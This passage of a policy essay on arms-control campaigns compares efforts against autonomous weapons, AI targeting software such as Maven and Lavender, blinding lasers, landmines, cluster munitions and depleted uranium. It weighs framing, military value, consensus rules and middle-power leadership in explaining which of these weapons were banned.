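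The movement against nuclear weapons has also taken up AI in nuclear command. At a meeting on 4 December 2026, the 75 states committed to the nuclear ban treaty called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control, and warned about AI in command systems. All nine countries that have or probably have nuclear weapons boycotted the meeting (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). Like responsible military AI, AI in nuclear command now appears in an adopted text. Whether countries adhere to it is harder to judge, because outsiders cannot see how their command systems work.

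### Software that suggests targets

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts could not keep up with the video from its drones. The resulting Maven Smart System combines drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources on a digital map. Image-recognition software marks possible objects of interest, and an operator can click on one to get its coordinates for an attack. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview based on her book, Bloomberg reporter Manson says the system draws on about 179 data feeds and that every American combatant command has it.

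The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons cover only systems that can attack without an operator's intervention, so software like Maven falls largely outside them. Maven can identify a tank and help an officer select it as a target, but the officer orders the strike and an ordinary aircraft may carry it out.

Seemingly small differences in terms can matter a great deal here. In 2022, when American staff began passing Maven's findings to Ukraine, they called them "points of information" to stay just short of the legal definition of a target. Ukraine sometimes attacked within seconds of an American find.

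The war in Gaza brought such systems wide public attention. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each one before authorising a strike. Another system, Habsora, reportedly suggested buildings to attack. The reports relied on unnamed intelligence officers, and the Israeli military said its systems were only tools to help analysts and did not identify militants.

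American forces struck 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began in February 2026. Manson says Maven was part of that effort. Anthropic's language model Claude was too, but she says it sped up the steps leading to a decision and did not find targets in images. Newsweek reported that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and that press accounts citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Opponents of targeting software could now point to real attacks, whatever the cause of the Minab strike.

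Maven came up at the Geneva exchange that June, nine years after the project began. Participants discussed responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill people, but agreed on none. Targeting software has therefore had public attention and formal discussion but has no text of its own.

### Why Stop Killer Robots widened its scope

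In 2025 Stop Killer Robots extended its work to AI-enabled targeting, decision-support systems and what it calls "the automation of harm". Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, explains the change in the campaign's *Annual Report 2025*, writing that the lack of rules on military AI was already contributing to significant harm to civilians in current wars.

Van Rooijen's other reason is the "pipeline of harm", in which somebody collects personal data without consent, somebody else uses it to control people, and algorithms eventually use it to pick out individuals to attack. On this view, autonomous weapons are only the last stage, and a campaign that starts there misses most of the process. The pipeline describes what +972 reported about Lavender better than the image of a robot does, because the central decision was whose name went on a list.

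The change also had tactical value, because the campaign hopes that new norms in neighbouring areas will press governments to negotiate the treaty, still its main objective. In its new mission statement, the campaign asks for a treaty only on autonomous weapons and for "legal and other norms" in the other areas. That is cautious, since targeting software is even harder to define than an autonomous weapon. A ban would have to distinguish a program that recommends targets from one that only sorts photographs, and Maven does both.

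### Surveillance and discrimination

Governments took most complaints about surveillance and biased algorithms to human rights bodies. In 2021 the UN's human rights chief called for a moratorium on AI systems that posed a serious risk to human rights. The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, opened a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it that day. Technical committees at the international standards bodies ISO and IEC have also published guidance on bias in AI.

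The Council of Europe treaty has gone further on the five steps than anything on autonomous weapons or frontier AI, because governments negotiated it and it binds those that ratify it. Rights groups lobbied over its content, but it had no slogan as well known as "killer robots". It builds on rights that its members had already accepted, which is a form of grafting, and it did not require any army to give up a weapon.

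But it does not cover national defence. The EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of facial recognition by police, also exempts military systems. A police force that uses software to pick out suspects may therefore face rules that do not apply to an army using similar software to pick out people to bomb. Neither set of negotiations covered targeting software.

Arguments at the UN about who should govern AI often complicate the human rights question. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that Russia drafted the text and that it calls for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. The United States and the EU objected, and the dispute was largely over the UN's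 role in governing AI.

### Did "killer robots" draw attention away from systems already in use?

The charge has some basis. Van Rooijen acknowledges that the campaign at first worked "solely" on autonomous weapons. It premiered *Slaughterbots*, a film about drones that did not yet exist, in the same year the Pentagon started Maven. Depicting a machine that acts alone also suggests that an attack is acceptable once a person has approved it, so an officer who spends 20 seconds approving each name can look like a safeguard.

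Campaigners can answer that they did notice this problem. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, and ICRAC published an open letter supporting them. The letter objected to targeted killing and warned that such software was a short step from drones that kill without supervision. The campaign had promoted the test of "meaningful human control" since 2013. That test also applies to an officer who barely looks at a target, so the campaign's principle covered the problem before its treaty demand did.

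Military secrecy explains part of the delay, since few outsiders knew how armies used targeting software until reporters found out. The REAIM summits also suggest that a label other than "killer robots" would not have achieved much more. Their hosts avoided that term and included targeting software, but three summits produced only voluntary texts, and neither the United States nor China endorsed the last one. A broader campaign might have got the software discussed a few years sooner, though probably not regulated.

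Many governments have a broader complaint about priorities. According to *Tech Won't Save Us* (Acheson, 2025), an editorial on that autumn's UN disarmament debates, most states mainly pleaded for an end to the wars under way, which armies were fighting with existing weapons. On that view, targeting software matters because it helps armies drop more ordinary bombs faster, and regulating the software would not restrict the bombs.

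## How much of the difference between campaigns is due to framing?

Framing probably explains how these dangers gained public attention better than it explains which of them governments banned. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen point out that much the same people have run the disarmament campaigns since 1992, using similar methods, with varying success. Something other than method must therefore account for much of the difference in results.

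The table compares the five issues covered so far with depleted uranium, whose opponents have campaigned since 2003 without getting a treaty. The count of years starts when organised campaigning began, which for blinding lasers was the first Red Cross meeting of experts.

| Issue | Visible victims | Clear category | Military value | Champion state | Voting rule | Years from campaign to treaty | Step reached |
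|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Many | Yes | Moderate, disputed | Canada | Consensus, then two-thirds | 5 (1992–1997) | Adherence |
| Blinding lasers | Almost none | Yes, once narrowed | Low | Sweden, with France | Consensus | 6 (1989–1995) | Adherence |
| Cluster munitions | Many | Yes, after long dispute | Moderate, disputed | Norway | Consensus, then two-thirds | 5 (2003–2008) | Adherence |
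| Autonomous weapons | Few confirmed | Working definition only | High and rising | None yet | Consensus | No treaty after 13 | Formal discussion |
| Frontier AI | None from the feared catastrophe | No | High, and commercial too | Britain in 2023 | None; each government decides whether to sign | No treaty after 3 | Adopted text, not binding |
| Depleted uranium | Disputed | Yes | Moderate; a substitute exists | None | Majority, in the General Assembly | No treaty after 23 | Formal discussion |

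The military value column is the least certain because armies and campaigners disagree about it. The number of years also depends on the starting point, and counting from Sweden's first proposal in 1973 would make the laser ban look far slower.

### Depleted uranium

Depleted uranium is the dense metal left over from enriching uranium for reactors or bombs. American and British forces fired depleted uranium shells at Iraqi tanks in 1991 because the metal pierces armour well. The impact creates a fine dust that is toxic and weakly radioactive. In *The Politics of Advocacy* (World Politics Review), Charli Carpenter mentions claims that the shells harm the health of thousands of people in conflict zones.

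Campaigners founded the International Coalition to Ban Uranium Weapons in October 2003. Belgium passed a national ban in 2007, and the UN General Assembly has since adopted a series of resolutions, with the United States, Britain and France voting against them. The resolutions call for caution, information and research but do not restrict the weapons. In 2023 the United States and Britain supplied depleted uranium shells to Ukraine.

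The campaign against depleted uranium weapons had several advantages on paper. The category is clear, since a shell either contains depleted uranium or it doesn't. The word "uranium" invites comparison with nuclear weapons, which makes it easy to graft the issue onto existing opposition to them. Armies can also use tungsten instead, as Germany does.

The campaign's main difficulty was probably showing the harm. A mine injury has an obvious cause, but a cancer that appears years after a war has many possible causes, and researchers have not established a clear link between the dust and illness among civilians. This case fits well with Keck and Sikkink's argument that campaigns need a short chain from cause to injury.

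Gatekeepers such as Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross also neglected depleted uranium, and Rosert and Sauer cite Carpenter's finding that this neglect went together with a lack of negotiations. That is only a correlation, and the gatekeepers may have kept their distance because the evidence of harm was weak. Carpenter asks why campaigners chose to ban weapons that did not yet exist instead of depleted uranium. One possible answer is that campaigners against an existing weapon have to prove it has injured people, which nobody expects of a campaign to prevent a new one.

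The Cluster Munition Coalition started a month after the uranium coalition and had a treaty within five years, so timing cannot explain their different results. But the cluster munitions campaign could point to visible injuries and had a gatekeeper and a champion state. The uranium campaign had none of these, so comparing the two does not show which mattered most.

### Military value and the great powers

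The simplest alternative to framing as an explanation is that major powers give up only the weapons they do not need. Blinding lasers fit this well. Rosert and Sauer note that the armed forces of about thirty countries had been interested in lasers since the 1960s. The 1995 protocol let them keep using lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable an enemy's sensors. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1989 to avoid "dangerous military activities", including the use of blinding lasers, although that agreement covered peacetime encounters between their forces.

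Autonomous weapons are at the other extreme. Supporters say these weapons need fewer people, react faster than an operator and work without a radio link. The war in Ukraine has made these advantages more valuable. In *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, calling drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation". Most of those drones still have a human pilot, but an army that keeps losing them to jamming has a strong reason to let them find targets on their own.

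Military value explains the bans on landmines and cluster munitions less well. Many armies valued both weapons, yet more than a hundred governments banned each of them. According to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), more than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions took part in the Oslo process, along with two-thirds of those that had made or used them. But the countries with the largest stockpiles did not take part. Military value therefore seems to be a better predictor of which governments will join a treaty than of whether a treaty will exist.

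Campaigners can also change how useful governments think a weapon is, as they did by publicising studies of landmines and the M-85 bomblet, so a weapon may look dispensable partly because a campaign succeeded. The European withdrawals from the mine treaty suggest that the effect of such persuasion can fade.

### The consensus rule

The consensus rule can't fully explain why campaigns fail, because the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned blinding lasers by consensus. The rule matters most when a powerful state wants to keep the weapon, so the table can't fully separate its effect from that of the weapon's military value.

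The treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons shows the effect of deciding by vote more clearly. The Netherlands voted against the final text in 2017, and under a consensus rule its objection alone would have blocked the treaty. The vote allowed the treaty to be adopted, but the nuclear-armed states stayed out, so it did not change their policy.

The landmine and cluster munitions conferences never had to use their two-thirds rules. Human Rights Watch argues that the possibility of a vote was enough, because a delegation that expects to lose has a reason to compromise. That is plausible, but the organisers' requirements for taking part may have mattered more than the voting rule, because most of the likely objectors had excluded themselves by not meeting them. To take full part in the final landmine talks, a government had to sign a declaration in Brussels promising to conclude a treaty by the end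 of 1997. The Oslo process on cluster munitions had a similar requirement, adopted in Wellington.

The campaign against depleted uranium weapons is a useful test case. Its supporters have won majority votes in the General Assembly for almost twenty years, but the resolutions still do not call for a ban.

### The post-Cold War moment

The landmine and laser bans date from a brief period when Russia and the West were on unusually good terms. The new interest in the security of individuals also helped the landmine campaign, which focused on civilians.

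But the cluster munitions treaty came in 2008 and the nuclear ban in 2017, so conditions favoured humanitarian treaties well beyond the 1990s. The period better explains the CCW's record. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) repeats the *Guardian*'s statement that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. This overlooks the 2003 protocol on leftover explosives, but that protocol deals mainly with clearing up after a war.

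Recent disputes have often had little to do with the weapons under discussion. Russia held up the agenda in March 2022 because its representatives could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly because of sanctions, and in November 2026 over the European Union's speaking rights. The consensus rule has not changed since 1995, but governments now use it in disputes about other issues.

### Leadership by middle powers

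Every successful campaign in the table had a government that took charge. Rosert and Sauer name Sweden and France for lasers, Canada for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. Norway, for example, paid for delegates from poorer countries to attend the conferences, with the UN Development Programme administering the money. Norway and a core group of other states also wrote the drafts and revised them after each conference.

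The core group also avoided the UN habit of printing every rival proposal in square brackets, a practice that overwhelmed the draft mandate on autonomous weapons in November 2026. Opponents can still disagree with a drafting group's text, but they have to argue against it instead of adding to it. Deadlines also helped. By Human Rights Watch's count, the landmine, cluster munitions and nuclear ban treaties each took seven to fifteen months from the start of the process to adoption.

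However, a state's leadership may be partly a result of a campaign's prospects, since a foreign minister is more likely to take up a cause that looks winnable. A champion state also need not want strict rules, as Britain led on frontier AI without wanting to regulate quickly.

Framing is still part of the explanation, because a clear and sympathetic cause is more appealing for a minister to lead. The photographs of amputees probably made it easier for Canada to take a diplomatic risk, but someone still had to invite the governments and write the drafts.

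### Does support in 2026 justify leaving the CCW?

In 2020 Rosert and Sauer judged that moving the autonomous weapons talks elsewhere was premature, for two reasons. Only 30 states then supported a ban, well short of Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third threshold, and Austria was the only EU member among them. There was also no champion state, since Norway and Canada had been fairly quiet.

The number of supporting states was never decisive on its own. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that only 25 states backed the Swedish declaration on cluster munitions in 2006, and that some people feared too few would come to Oslo. They think going ahead with the meeting succeeded because the 25 included several European middle powers and support was visibly growing.

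On both points, the campaign against autonomous weapons is in a much better position now. In 2026, 76 states, more than a third of UN members, were ready to negotiate on the experts' text. The strictest count includes only the 50 states that joined Ireland's call for a negotiating mandate, which is less than a third of members but slightly more than the 46 states that signed the Oslo declaration. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the 50 included France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, so the supporters are no longer mostly from the global South.

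Leadership has improved less. Seven countries proposed a year of treaty negotiations in October 2026, and all but Panama had helped lead earlier efforts to ban weapons. Austria, Ireland and Mexico belonged to the core groups behind the landmine, cluster munitions and nuclear ban treaties. Belgium helped lead the work on landmines, New Zealand on cluster munitions and Brazil on nuclear weapons. But none of the seven has yet invited governments to a separate conference.

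Rosert and Sauer's judgement is therefore out of date on the number of supporters, but only partly out of date on leadership. Some of the support is weak, since France and Germany accepted less than a binding protocol once the November conference began.

The November decision makes it harder to leave the CCW now. In 2006 the CCW's weak mandate gave Norway a good reason to leave, but this time the members have agreed to work on an instrument until 2028, so a hesitant government can reasonably ask to wait. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen that a new "Oslo process" depends on the results of the next two years and on whether the treaty's supporters are willing to change forums.

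### Voting inside the CCW

Rosert and Sauer instead proposed staying and lobbying for majority voting, a reform that Rosert later set out in more detail. They hoped it would also restore the convention's original purpose and help future campaigns. Majority voting would keep the talks in the forum where Russia, China and the United States already sit.

A vote might have produced a negotiating mandate in November 2026, since a clear majority supported one early in the week. But according to Rauf, the conference never formally adopted its rules of procedure. Supporters would first have had to settle the voting rules.

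A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so one adopted by vote over Russian and American objections would probably have much the same members as a treaty negotiated elsewhere. It would have an existing secretariat and a recognised place in the law of war, but its supporters would risk a walkout from a convention that still binds the major powers to other rules.

### A strong treaty or a modest text?

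Human Rights Watch makes the fullest case for leaving. It blames the CCW's lack of progress on the absence of a shared goal, the consensus rule, the lack of deadlines and repeated attempts to limit the role of campaigners. It wants supporters to negotiate a treaty either in a process of their own or through the General Assembly, and it answers four objections:

- **Leaving would look like bad faith.** The guiding principles of 2019 call the CCW "an appropriate framework", which does not make it the only one, and talks there could continue.
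- **An outside treaty would lack authority.** The UN Secretary-General is the official depositary of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. The landmine ban has more members than any CCW protocol, which is still true after the recent withdrawals.
- **The major military powers would stay out.** A treaty would still make the weapons disreputable and so influence governments that had not joined.
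- **Humanitarian negotiators would neglect security.** A treaty could cover development and production, which matter most for an arms race, whereas the law of war mainly governs use.

The reply about the major powers is the weakest. The United States largely stopped using landmines without joining the ban, but it later gave Ukraine both landmines and cluster munitions. Autonomous weapons may also be harder to stigmatize, because they cause no distinctive injury.

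Human Rights Watch was also too pessimistic about the CCW. It wrote in 2022 that the forum could at best produce a voluntary commitment. Four years later, the members had agreed on a definition, a set of elements and work on an instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) is more flexible, arguing that the experts' work can help provide a basis for a treaty. If talks move to another forum, delegates could take the definition with them.

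Solovyeva and Hynek instead suggest a less ambitious text based on the "lowest common denominator". A weak rule that the largest armies obey could prevent more harm than a strict one they ignore. The laser protocol is the best precedent, because a narrow text was enough to stop an American weapon that was close to production. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), negotiators made a similar case for their compromise in November, calling it better than nothing and saying it showed that UN disarmament talks could still work.

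A modest text has two problems. Human Rights Watch warns that voluntary guidelines would make the weapons respectable, since any army that followed them could claim approval. Treaty supporters rejected the 2011 protocol on cluster munitions for the same reason. The American and Russian deletions of September 2026 suggest that the major powers may not accept even a modest text.

The landmine treaties suggest that governments can accept a weak agreement and still negotiate a stronger one later. The United States, Russia, China and India accepted the CCW's weaker 1996 rules on mines, while most other countries joined the full ban. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could finish a modest text in Geneva and then negotiate a stronger one among themselves. But the modest text could take so long that armies come to depend on the weapons first.

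### What six cases can and cannot show

Six cases are enough to disprove a few simple claims. The ban on blinding lasers shows that states can ban a weapon that has few victims, even when they need consensus to do it. Depleted uranium shows that a clear category and a frightening name do not guarantee a campaign's success, even where states can vote instead of needing consensus.

The six cases are too few to measure how much each factor contributed. If the first five factors in the table were yes-or-no questions, they would allow 32 combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge a similar limit in their own comparison, which cannot rank the ingredients of a successful campaign or show which combinations are enough. Their claim that it confirms the ingredients are necessary also seems too strong, because they studied two successes and one unfinished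 campaign, and an ingredient that two successes share may be just as common among failures.

The cases are also not independent. Cluster munition campaigners borrowed the taboo against landmines, the landmine campaign's staff and much of the landmine treaty's text, so their success is partly a repeat of the earlier one. The results for autonomous weapons and frontier AI could also look quite different by 2028.

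Another problem is that researchers mostly study campaigns that became famous. Five of the six in the table did, and the sixth, against depleted uranium, still attracted enough attention for a national ban and UN votes. If obscure campaigns used equally vivid language and failed, the table will make vivid language look more effective than it is. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think such failures are likely, because competition leads groups to launch campaigns that lack money and political support.

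A better test would start with a list, made before the results were known, of every weapon that anyone proposed to ban in a given year. Researchers could record how campaigners described each weapon and follow all the proposals for twenty years. Carpenter's 2009 interviews came closest to this.
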